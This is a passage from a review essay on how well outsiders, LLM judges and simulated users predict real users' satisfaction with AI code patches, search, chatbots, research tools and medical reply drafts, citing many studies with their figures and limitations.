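The stable revert share can be reconciled with METR's finding that maintainers refused 61% of AI patches that had passed the tests. The company's developers could choose which AI work to submit and revise it before the merge, while METR's maintainers saw unrevised first attempts. A revert is also a much cruder signal than a maintainer's objection, because a team will undo a change that breaks the product, but not usually one that is long-winded or ignores a convention. The stable revert share is therefore reasonable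 evidence against a sudden rise in serious faults, but it doesn't refute the complaints about code quality.

Developers can also repair a faulty change without undoing it. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than other work, but He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. After adjusting for how busy developers were, they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They call this check coarse because they could not see whether the later fix touched the same files.

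By 2026, a merge was much weaker evidence that someone had read the code. The share of changes that received any human review had fallen from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person had fallen from about 39% to 21%. Automated review had risen from 19% to 84%. The company still merged about 85% of changes, down from 91%.

In open-source projects, merged AI patches needed somewhat more repair than human ones. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later fixes to the code each patch introduced. In the first half of 2025, 3.68% of merged patches from AI agents drew such a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI patches (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is probably real but small, a little over one extra fix per 100 merges. It may also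 depend heavily on which agent is used, since *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that several measures of quality and upkeep vary more between AI agents than between agents and people.

A patch may go unrevised because nobody noticed its fault. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI patches that were supposed to make programs faster. Of 30 that real projects had merged, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Reviewers had asked for a measurement in only 3% of cases. In 17 of 28 merged patches, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown whether the patch improved speed. An evaluator who times the code is a better judge of such improvements than the maintainer who accepted the patch.

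## Searches and conversations rated by users and by outsiders

None of the studies of managers, clients and maintainers recorded what a user thought of the same output. Users' and outsiders' ratings of the same exchange are easier to collect and compare with search engines and chatbots, where a person asks, reads and reacts within a few minutes.

### Search engines and hired assessors

Search researchers have relied on outsiders to judge relevance for decades. They give assessors a written description of what someone wants to know, and the assessors mark the relevant documents. A team can then score any search engine against those marks without involving any searchers.

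In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (2000), Hersh, Turpin and colleagues tested whether a search engine that scores better on past queries also helps the people who use it. They compared an old method of ranking documents with a newer one that had scored 81% higher. Twelve librarians and twelve graduate students then spent up to 20 minutes on each of six questions, such as which countries import Cuban sugar, and saved newspaper articles that contained answers. The participants found 39% of the possible answers with the newer method and 33% with the old one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

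This is weaker evidence against assessors than it looks. On these six questions, the newer method's advantage in the assessor-based score was only 17.6%, almost the same as the searchers' gain of 18.2%, and a study with 24 people and six questions could easily miss a real improvement of that size. The results for individual questions are more of a problem, because the newer method had a higher assessor-based score on at least four of the six, but the searchers' gain came entirely from the question about Cuban sugar.

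Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, had another 24 people look up the answers to six factual questions, and again found no significant gain from the better-scoring engine. Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues (2008), in *The Good and the Bad System*, did find a gain in a larger experiment, in which 56 students searched on 56 topics using either the best or the worst of three engines for each topic. Students saved 3.4 relevant documents per topic with the best engine and 2.2 with the worst. On the topics where the best engine scored only about 30% higher, they saved 2.5 and 2.3, a difference that could be due to chance. The engines' scores in the two earlier experiments differed by no more than about 30%, so assessors' marks probably predict searchers' success only when one engine is much better than the other.

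These engines are long obsolete, and the experiments tested something narrower than satisfaction. The researchers assigned the topics, so nobody was searching for their own reasons. In the 2000 and 2008 experiments, assessors also decided what counted as a success. An article that a searcher found useful didn't count if an assessor had marked it irrelevant.

### The same conversations rated twice

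Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, collected ratings from both users and outsiders for conversations about the users' own questions. For 45 days from November 2021, 51 people at a university put their questions to a chat-based search assistant. No search system of the time could hold such a conversation well enough, so another 25 participants played the assistant and looked up the answers online. Users rated each reply, and the conversation as a whole, from 0 to 4.

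Nine annotators, in groups of three, then read the records and tried to rate them as the user would. They agreed poorly at first, so the researchers had them revise their ratings in stages. The table gives the results for whole conversations. Its second column shows Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Stage | Kappa among annotators | Same grade as the user | Same grade, counting 3 and 4 as one |
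|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | −0.13 | 33% | 62% |
| Told that they disagreed | 0.18 | 31% | 62% |
| Shown one another's ratings | 0.40 | 36% | 64% |
| After a group discussion | 0.96 | 35% | 63% |

After the discussion, the annotators agreed almost completely with one another, but their grades matched the users' ratings hardly more often than before. When a user had rated one conversation above another, the annotators' grades put the two in the same order 71% of the time, both before and after the discussion.

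The figures for matching the user would probably be higher across all 1,131 conversations that the researchers collected. The percentages fit whole numbers out of 159, which suggests that they cover only 159 conversations, most likely ones that the annotators had disagreed about. When all three annotators gave the same grade from the start, the user also gave that grade 62% of the time, or 91% if 3 and 4 are counted as one grade. Outsiders are therefore fairly good at recognising a satisfied user when they all agree, and much of the remaining disagreement is over "satisfied" versus "very satisfied".

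When annotators split two to one over whether a conversation was satisfactory, the user agreed with the lone annotator 36% of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses a majority vote among three evaluators, so the vote can overrule an evaluator who judged as the user would have.

Chu and colleagues also examined 33 conversations where the user's and the annotators' ratings were at least two points apart. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them. Eight of those users thought the replies were too short to be useful and three thought they were too long. Others complained of slow, one-sided, aggressive or out-of-date replies, and eight gave no reason. Some of these faults are hard to see in a finished transcript, because an annotator doesn't have to wait for the replies and may not know that a price or an opening time has changed.

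Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, found a similar gap with four early social chatbots. Participants acted out an emotional situation with a chatbot, so they were only partly users, and then rated the conversation. Three outsiders later rated the record. The outsiders barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.05 and 0.11). Their ratings of individual conversations correlated with the participants' at 0.32, while GPT-4's correlated at 0.58. When ratings were averaged for each chatbot, the correlation between outsiders and participants was 0.97, though with only four chatbots this is not a demanding test.

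### Predicting a like or a dislike

The largest recent comparison, *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), uses feedback from people who were using a popular Chinese AI assistant for their own purposes, drawn from more than 70,000 logged interactions. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, on the team behind its Yuanbao assistant. In one test, an evaluator sees the conversation so far, the user's latest request and the assistant's reply, and predicts whether the user's feedback was positive or negative. Half of the 2,000 cases are positive, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

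Three people with more than three years' experience in customer-service call centres each judged 50 cases and were right on 68%, 74% and 66% of them. The team also tested 26 language models, none among today's strongest, and trained its own judge on about 17,000 other replies that users had rated.

| Evaluator | All cases | Satisfied users recognised | Dissatisfied users recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
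| Customer-service staff, average | 69% | about 65% | about 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Tencent's trained judge | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

With equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users, Cohen's kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. Kappa was 0.39 for the staff on average and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the untrained models. The staff's result is imprecise because they made only 150 judgements between them. Their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 76%, so it is not clear that the model was better.

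The staff missed about a quarter of the dissatisfied users and took about a third of the satisfied ones to be dissatisfied. All 26 models erred in the other direction, more often taking dissatisfied users to be satisfied. DeepSeek V3, an extreme case, would have passed 94% of the replies when only half had pleased the user. Three of the better models recognised fewer of the dissatisfied users when the team let them use rating scales or detailed scoring guides than when they answered with a plain yes or no.

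It would be natural to conclude that an LLM judge always makes an assistant look better than it is, but that depends on how many users are satisfied. If s is the share of satisfied users, and Claude Opus 4.7 keeps the error rates in the table, its acceptance rate is:

acceptance rate = 0.891 × s + 0.385 × (1 − s)

The 0.385 is the share of dissatisfied users that the judge takes to be satisfied.

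| Users actually satisfied | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 78% | 78% |
| 80% | 79% |
| 90% | 84% |

The judge overestimates satisfaction when fewer than 78% of users are satisfied and underestimates it when more are. It also halves every difference between systems, so an improvement from 80% to 90% would look like only five points, which a small test could easily miss. Its verdicts on individual replies are even less reliable. If 90 out of 100 users are satisfied, the judge will flag about 16 replies, and only six of those will have displeased the user.

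The choice of judge has an even larger effect. In another test, models wrote new replies to requests where the user had disliked the original reply. GPT-5.2 judged 78.3% of its own replies satisfactory, while Tencent's trained judge rated only 30.8% of them satisfactory. The true figure is unknown because the original users never saw the new replies. Tencent's judge was trained on real user feedback, but it is still an evaluator, and it was wrong about almost a quarter of the users in the first test.

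Evaluators may be less accurate at predicting real feedback than they were on this test. To build the test, the team had one language model pick out failed conversations and another score them for qualities such as credibility and severity, then kept only those with high scores. This probably removed many cases where the user's displeasure makes no sense to an outsider, which are the cases an evaluator is most likely to get wrong.

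The team also sorted the negative cases by cause:

| Apparent cause | Share of negative cases |
|---|---|
| Too long or repetitive | 34.3% |
| Task left incomplete | 24.8% |
| Request misunderstood | 11.5% |
| Factual error | 11.0% |
| Unreliable information | 10.1% |
| All other causes | 8.3% |

These are an evaluator's guesses, since Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each case and people checked the resulting categories. If they are roughly right, checking the facts would not have revealed most of the dissatisfied users' complaints. The low share of factual errors doesn't show that the answers were accurate, however, because a user who doesn't notice an error has no reason to click "dislike".

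### What users' replies add

A user who is unhappy with an answer may explain why in the next message. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether such messages contain information that a language model could not infer from the conversation. They collected 1,000 cases from public records of people talking to chatbots. In each case, a model revised the original answer twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it.

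Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3 8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

The researchers then showed a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the conversation and both revisions, but not the complaint, and asked which revision was better. This judge preferred the revision made without the complaint in more than half of the cases. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of the time for Qwen3 8B.

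These figures have a serious weakness. Another automated check decided whether a revision had fixed the problem, and it agreed poorly with a person's verdicts on 63 real cases (Cohen's kappa was 0.24). In some of the cases where the judge seemed to be wrong, the revision may not have fixed the problem.

In a cleaner test, the researchers planted errors in good answers and wrote the complaints themselves. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. The automated check agreed well with people in this test (kappa was 0.81). When only the revision made with the complaint had removed the error, the judge picked that revision 54.6% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.8% for Qwen3 8B. The effect is therefore real, but it is less dramatic in these more reliable figures.

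When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in a planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It went wrong when the revisions also differed in other ways. Revisions made without a complaint contained more stylistic changes and fewer substantive ones, and the judge appears to have favored the more polished style. It also did worse on problems that a similar model had been unable to fix without help, which suggests that a model struggles to judge answers it couldn't have corrected itself.

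The experiment probably understates how much users know that judges don't. The researchers kept only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which ruled out about half. For example, they would have dropped a complaint from someone who asked for a pasta recipe and then explained that it had to be vegan, because an outside judge couldn't have known that beforehand. But nobody asked the users whether they preferred the revised answers, so the experiment measures whether a judge notices that a complaint has been addressed, not whether the user would have been satisfied.

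### Guessing what a simulated user would prefer

Some recent studies have no real users whose satisfaction an evaluator could misjudge. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) had language models play customers booking hotels and restaurants. Each customer had one marked personality trait, such as anxiety or hostility. The researchers wanted to know whether customers would be happier with a booking assistant that adapted to their personality, so they had two LLM judges decide which of two assistants the customer would have found more satisfying.

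To check the LLM judges, Shoaeinaeini and colleagues gave 175 pairs of conversations to annotators recruited online, two per pair. The annotators chose the better assistant or answered "about the same". They agreed with each other 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.189), or 65.1% with ties left out (kappa 0.304). The judges agreed with the annotators more often, 59.0% of the time with ties and 76.3% without. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges are reliable.

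The LLM judges' agreement with the annotators establishes little. Suppose each pair has one answer that most outsiders would give, and each annotator gives it 77.5% of the time. Two annotators would then agree in 0.775² + 0.225² = 65.1% of cases, as they did here. A judge that always gave the popular answer would match an annotator 77.5% of the time, close to the 76.3% that the researchers observed. The LLM judges may therefore be very good at guessing what a typical outsider would guess, but simulated customers can't show whether a typical outsider is right about anxious or hostile customers. The researchers acknowledge that they measured presumed satisfaction, and they call for tests with real users.

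Low agreement of this kind is common when outsiders rate conversations. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn, and their average kappa was 0.33. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items. On those items, an LLM judge giving yes-or-no verdicts matched them 93% of the time, but where no more than two of the five agreed, it matched the most common label only about 75% of the time. A team that tests its LLM judge mainly on clear cases will therefore overestimate how often it agrees with human annotators.

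### Why outsiders and users disagree

Part of the gap comes from how people use a scale. An outsider and a user can have the same opinion of a reply, but one gives it a 3 and the other a 4, which is why merging those grades raised agreement so much in the study by Chu and colleagues. This disagreement matters little if a team only wants to know whether a reply was acceptable.

The rest of the gap is harder to remove because the outsider lacks something the user has, such as full knowledge of the request. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users. The simulated user starts with a full description of what it needs and reveals it only through the conversation, while the outside raters see the conversation and the result. The simulated user's ratings separated successful results from failed ones better than the outside raters' did. The gap is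 likely to be widest for work that depends on who asked for it, such as a personalised research report.

Annotators sometimes lack the experience of using the assistant. The research team pays them to read every word, so a reply three times longer than necessary bothers them less than it bothers someone looking for a phone number on a busy street. A user may also have asked the same question twice already and be annoyed by a reply that would have been fine the first time. The annotator can see the repetition in the record but hasn't had to put up with it.

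Chu and colleagues tried to predict which of two conversations a user had rated higher. Using the annotators' grades for individual replies, together with when the user had continued or stopped, they were right 70% of the time. With the user's own grades for the replies, they were right up to 88% of the time. Users therefore combine their impressions of individual replies into an overall verdict in a fairly predictable way, but outsiders misjudge those impressions.

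When Hong and colleagues had language models first infer the user's expertise, goal and mood from the conversation, the models' accuracy as evaluators rose by 4.5 percentage points on average. General instructions to reason step by step made no consistent difference. Training on real feedback also helped, but even the trained judge reached only 77.2% accuracy.

Perfect accuracy may not be possible, because users, like the labellers in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, may not always repeat their own verdicts. Without knowing how consistent users are, nobody can tell how much of the trained judge's 23% error rate comes from the judge. A team could measure users' consistency by showing them some of their own earlier conversations and asking them to rate the replies again.

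When an outsider and a user disagree, the user may be the one who is mistaken. Her rating is the right measure of whether she was satisfied, but she may have been satisfied without getting what she needed.

### Who leaves feedback

Logged feedback comes from real users, but very few of them give it. Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes in a sample of 40,000 conversations, or about one in 600. Most people don't click a feedback button because it takes effort and doesn't help with their own task.

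Users who click a feedback button may be quite unlike those who don't, and this selection bias can make feedback misleading in either direction. Suppose 900 of an assistant's 1,000 users are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones click, the log will contain nine likes and five dislikes, which suggests 64% satisfaction when the true figure is 90%. A second assistant satisfies only 800 of its 1,000 users, but the dissatisfied ones mostly give up without clicking, so 1% of each group leaves feedback. Its log will contain eight likes and two dislikes, or 80%, and it will look better than the first assistant even though it is worse. Collecting a million more conversations would make these percentages more precise but would not correct the ranking.

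Tencent's data was also selective because the logs came only from users who had joined a programme and agreed to share them. These users may be more patient with the product, or more demanding, than average. The test deliberately has equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so it can show how well an evaluator tells the two apart, but not how many of the assistant's users are satisfied.

Behaviour is a more plentiful source of feedback. For every dislike in the sample, the team counted about 160 cases of a user repeating a request and 73 of a user rephrasing one. It also looked for users who replied too quickly to have read a long answer. But these signs are ambiguous. Someone who repeats a request for a birthday message may have disliked the first one or may want a second to choose from. The researchers point out that sharing an answer can be a recommendation or a complaint. They therefore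 had a language model check the cases their rules had picked out, so an evaluator again decided what the user had felt.

Silence is the hardest behaviour to interpret, because a user who gives up and a user who gets the right answer straight away both stop typing, and the two endings can look the same in the log. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of conversations ended as soon as the assistant replied poorly to the complaint. Many of those users had presumably given up.

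Asking a random sample of users a short question immediately after an answer would avoid much of this bias, if most of them responded. The team could show the same conversations, without the users' responses, to its annotators and its LLM judge, and measure how often each was wrong about ordinary users. These include the users who never click anything, who outnumber those who do by hundreds to one.

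## A research assistant tested by AI judges and then by 21 researchers

A team can also sit with users while they work, which gets verdicts from people who would never click a feedback button. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) did this with 21 researchers in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, after testing the same system with simulated users and LLM judges. Few studies let readers compare the findings of each kind of test so directly.

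### What MyScholarQA does

The system, MyScholarQA, is a deep research tool: it searches the scientific literature for an answer to a question and writes a long report with citations. It also tries to fit the report to the person asking, in three steps:

1. The researcher picks some papers, and a language model writes a profile of her from them. The profile's statements cover what she knows, how she does research, how she writes, whom she writes for and what she believes.
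2. She asks a question, and the tool proposes actions for the report, such as adding a section on metrics. Some draw on her profile and others only on the question.
3. The tool finds papers, writes the report and highlights the passages that carry out each action.

She can edit or switch off any statement or action along the way. In an early trial, all five students preferred these reports to generic ones from the older tool that MyScholarQA builds on.

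### The test without users

For the first test, the team paired 100 research questions from an existing benchmark with simulated researchers. Each simulated researcher was a set of computer science papers with the same first author. Some authors' work was close to the question's topic, some was loosely related and some was distant, for a total of 291 pairs. The authors were real people, but they had not asked the questions and never saw the results.

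MyScholarQA did well with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the LLM judge. The judge rated 97.1% of the profile statements as consistent with the papers they cited. It chose the personalised actions over the generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the actions. The reports covered 91.4% of the points a good answer needed, and MyScholarQA came first among six systems on three of five measures.

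The judge was fairly accurate on the yes-or-no questions. One of the researchers rated samples without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 82% to 97% of them. But the comparison of actions was close to circular. A model had written one of the lists of actions from the profile, and the judge was given that same profile and picked the list that suited it better. The five students in the early trial had liked the two kinds of action about equally.

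Testing with AI judges is common in the field. Balepur and colleagues read 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 17 or 18 used LLM judges (Balepur and colleagues give both figures), and only ten of those checked whether the judge was reliable. Two of the 31 studied real end users, one with eight people and the other with 1,233. The search covered only papers with "personalized" or "personalization" in the title, so it may have missed some user studies.

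### What the researchers objected to

The 21 researchers were computer scientists hired through Upwork, and most already used OpenAI's deep research tool. Each brought five papers and three questions of their own to a 90-minute session and commented aloud while using MyScholarQA. They were satisfied with 73% of the items they judged. Each item was a single profile statement, a single action or the way the report carried out an action, so the figure doesn't mean that 73% of whole reports were satisfactory. It is close to an acceptance rate with a very strict threshold, because the team later defined "satisfied" as wanting no change, however minor.

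One of the authors sorted the complaints into 20 kinds. The nine most common were:

| Part | Complaint | Share of complaints about that part |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Wrong terms or details for the researcher's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Claims something about all her work that fits only some of it | 17.9% |
| Profile | Describes a habit that everyone in the field shares | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast, such as "X, not Y" for someone who does Y | 12.2% |
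| Actions | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Actions | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong format or style | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of an action | 22.8% |

The LLM judge's instructions explain how it missed some of these errors. The judge had to pass a profile statement that seemed true even if some of the cited papers were irrelevant, so it could pass a claim that generalized from one paper to a researcher's whole career. To decide whether an action suited the question, the judge checked only whether the two conflicted. For a question about the best datasets for question answering, the instructions gave "Focus on Extractive Question Answering", a single branch of the subject, as an example of an action with no conflict. A researcher who wanted the whole subject would call that too narrow, which was the most common complaint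 about actions. If a report had to include a section on metrics, the judge passed it as long as it had one, even if the section was uninformative.

Balepur and colleagues overstate when they call all nine errors invisible to their first test. It measured how often reports followed the actions (83.2%) and how often actions conflicted with the question, and these measures overlap with two of the nine errors. Running the first test's metrics on the outputs from the researchers' sessions would show how many of the disliked outputs they catch.

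Other complaints depended on facts that only the researchers knew. Some profile statements were true but described things the researcher did not care about. Some researchers rejected a sensible action because they doubted the tool could carry it out.

*MemUse* (2026), a study of assistants that remember earlier conversations, found a related gap. More memory made an assistant better at answering direct questions about the past, but users' average satisfaction hardly changed.

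The sessions also had limits. Researchers had about 15 minutes each for their reports, too little to check many sources, and only about 10% of the complaints about reports concerned factual mistakes or bad citations. The LLM judge did check citations and found about 8% of them inaccurate. When the tool failed to highlight content that was in a report, some participants concluded that the report lacked it. Nobody followed up with the researchers to see whether the reports had helped their work.

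The 1,044 judgements also come from just 21 people in one field using one tool, and chemists or historians might have complained about other things. The study is good evidence that such errors exist, but its percentages are only a rough guide to how common they are elsewhere.

### Four judges against a constant guess

Balepur and colleagues tested whether the LLM judge had missed the errors only because nobody had asked it about them. They had four LLM judges predict whether a researcher had liked or disliked an output, for one kind of error at a time. The judges saw the same papers, actions and highlighted text as the researcher, along with a description of the error and six worked examples. For every disliked output, the test included two that the same researcher had liked, one chosen at random and one for its similar style.

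A program that always answered "liked" would therefore be right 67% of the time. This is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. None of the four judges beat it on any of the nine errors. Without that baseline, an accuracy of 65% would look like a modest success because it is well above the 50% expected from a coin toss. The Remote Labor Index's 94.4% agreement was likewise hard to interpret without a majority-class baseline.

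A judge can still be useful if it fails to beat the baseline. Suppose a researcher dislikes 30 of 90 outputs. Always guessing "liked" is right 60 times but finds none of the 30. A judge that finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 19 liked outputs is right 59 times, one fewer. Yet almost half of the outputs it flags are bad, compared with 23% of those it passes, and Cohen's kappa is 0.27. For a developer looking for outputs to fix, this judge is much more useful than always guessing "liked". Reporting how many disliked and liked outputs each judge identified correctly, as Hong and colleagues did for Tencent's logged feedback, would show whether any of the four was useful in this way.

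The test was also small. The published percentages imply between 18 and 43 complaints, and so between 54 and 129 cases, for each of the nine errors. On the smallest set, a judge had to be right at least 43 times out of 54 (80%) to beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, and even more often after the team corrected for running many tests. A fairly good judge could fall short of that by chance, but chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the judges stayed below the baseline when the team changed the number of examples or left out the description of the error.

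The AI judges were general-purpose models that were prompted to do the job but not trained for it, and none is newer than early 2026. Balepur and colleagues accept that a judge trained on more user feedback might succeed.

### Simulated users who hold a conversation

MyScholarQA's simulated researchers were only sets of papers, so they could not object to anything. In other benchmarks, a language model plays the user and talks to the assistant. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) checks whether its simulated users keep to their assigned character and facts, which they do 95.7% of the time. But a simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike any real person.

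Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

The simulators were easier to serve than real customers. People wrote very short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49%. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might only ask for help with a return. GPT-5.1 gave the assistant higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and willingness to use it again. Instructions meant to make one simulator more lifelike made it less like people overall.

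An inflated success rate matters less to a team that only wants to know which of two assistants is better. Zhou and colleagues used one assistant for their main comparison, so they do not show whether simulators rank assistants wrongly. But *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user, so testing two assistants with different simulators could easily reverse their ranking. The simulators were also the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

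Even the people in such studies are imperfect users, because the researchers pay them to act out a customer's request. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that neither they nor the simulators can decide they no longer want the product. For a shop, that may be the most important decision a real customer makes.

### Judges that know the user's past ratings

LLM judges might do better with more information about the user. MyScholarQA's judges had a researcher's papers but no long record of what she had liked before. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (May 2026), Wang, Guo and colleagues gave a judge such a record.

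The data come from 115 people who talked to AI assistants in Chinese about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. The team supplied the tasks, but participants followed their own preferences. They rated each reply from 1 to 5, and about 84% of the replies got a 4 or 5, which counted as satisfied.

To judge a reply about travel, for example, the model read the user's ratings from the other three kinds of task. It then wrote a memory of what separated that user's 3s from 4s and 4s from 5s. A final step rescaled the model's scores to match the spread of the user's earlier ratings. The main test covered 90 users and 6,474 replies, with the small model Qwen3 8B as the judge.

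The table compares this judge with three alternatives. F1 combines the share of dissatisfied replies that a judge finds with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The last row is calculated from the 84%, assuming the test had the same mix.

| Method | Weighted kappa with the user | F1 for dissatisfied replies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with a memory of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |
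| Copying the user's rating of a similar earlier reply | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Best result from five judges without user history | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Flagging every reply as unsatisfactory | 0 | 0.27 |

Knowledge of the user clearly helps. Four of the five judges without it did worse at finding replies that users disliked than flagging every reply would. But even the judge with a memory would probably do worse than the baseline that outperformed MyScholarQA's judges. After rescaling, it should flag about as many replies as users disliked, or 16 in 100. With an F1 of 0.37, about six of those flags would be right, so it would miss ten replies that users disliked and wrongly flag ten others. It would then be right 80% of the time, compared with 84% for always guessing "satisfied". To do better than that, it would need more than half of its flags to be right.

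Part of the gain also comes from information about how generously each user rates. The kappa figures pool all 90 users, so a judge agrees more often if it gives high scores to replies for users who usually rate highly. Copying a user's old rating achieves most of the same agreement without judging the new reply. MyScholarQA's judges couldn't improve their agreement this way, because every disliked output came with two that the same person had liked.

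He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested for this more directly in *PERSONAJUDGE*. They gave LLM judges up to eight earlier verdicts from each of 32 trained annotators, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasons. The annotators had compared pairs of replies and could choose either one or neither. The recommended set-up matched their verdicts 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the same model without the examples. Overall, though, the personalised judges did no better than always guessing each annotator's most common answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges matched that annotator's verdict 36% to 37% of the time, barely above the 33% expected by chance. The annotators were evaluators, not users, and the models were old, but the result suggests that a judge mostly learns a person's habits from their history.

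Better models should narrow the gap. On a subset of 20 users, replacing Qwen3 8B with GPT-5.4 mini raised weighted kappa from 0.34 to 0.42, and much stronger models now exist. Giving a judge more history can also mislead it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the user wanted an anniversary gift, and the judge marked the reply down for ignoring travel and language-learning requirements that came from other conversations.

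Wang and colleagues present their judge as a way to screen models before a user study, not as a replacement for one. They used it to score seven newer models' replies to 300 of the original requests, and it predicted that users would be satisfied with 86% to 99% of the replies, depending on the model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 ranked first, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but no user has rated any of the seven models' replies. Checking the whole ranking with the original participants would take 2,100 ratings, about a quarter as many as they had already given.

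## Medical answers and drafts judged by experts and then put to use

In medicine, researchers have followed up expert ratings of AI text by recording what people did when they received such text. The two uses they have studied closely are drafting replies to patients' messages for hospital staff and advising the public on what to do about symptoms.

### Chatbot answers that clinicians preferred to doctors'

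The best-known expert ratings date from ChatGPT's first weeks. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 medical questions that verified physicians had answered on a Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals from a group of five compared each pair of replies without knowing who had written which, and they preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

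The professionals also rated each reply for quality and empathy on five-point scales. The table gives the share of replies whose average rating reached each threshold.

| Threshold | Chatbot | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Quality at least "acceptable" | 97.4% | 72.8% |
| Quality at least "good" | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| At least "empathetic" | 45.1% | 4.6% |

The physicians were volunteers writing to strangers, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for the chatbot. Against the longest quarter of physicians' replies, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62.0%. Empathy also seems to have influenced the evaluators. One person had hit their head on a metal bar, and the physician replied with a list of warning signs. The evaluators rated this reply higher for quality on average than the chatbot's (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred the chatbot's, which they found far more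 empathetic.

All five evaluators had also co-written the study, and they did not check the replies separately for accuracy. The people who had asked the questions took no part. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large group of online participants, who had not asked the questions either. They also rated the chatbot's replies higher, and they found a reply more empathetic if they believed a physician had written it, whoever the real author was.

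Newer models are still rated higher than physicians on such forum questions. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, more than 90% of ratings for Gemini 2.5 Pro were favourable on nine of ten qualities. At least 45% of ratings for replies by Reddit users labelled as physicians were unfavourable on nine of the ten.

The result does not hold everywhere. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports that physicians did better than ChatGPT at answering real questions about drug treatment. But the evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time, so their ratings may partly reflect their opinion of AI.

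### What clinicians did with the drafts

Ayers and colleagues suggested that chatbots could draft replies for clinicians to edit. Stanford's hospital system tried this for five weeks in July and August 2023. GPT-4 wrote the drafts inside Epic's patient-record software, and clinicians could click either "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the 162 clinicians started from an available draft 20% of the time on average. The rate was 44% for primary care pharmacists and 15% for physicians and other senior clinicians in primary care. The 20% average counts each clinician equally, regardless of how many messages they answered. Across all replies for which a draft was available, clinicians started from the draft about 14% of the time (an average of 8.6 out of 59.4 replies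 per clinician).

Replies took 11.8 seconds longer on average than before the pilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply a 95% interval from about 6 seconds saved to 29 seconds added. But this average covers every reply, and clinicians started only about 15% of their replies from a draft, partly because a quarter of replies had none available. Saving 40 seconds on each reply started from a draft would have lowered the average by only 6 seconds. The tool therefore did not save much time overall in the pilot, but a draft may still have helped when a clinician chose to use it.

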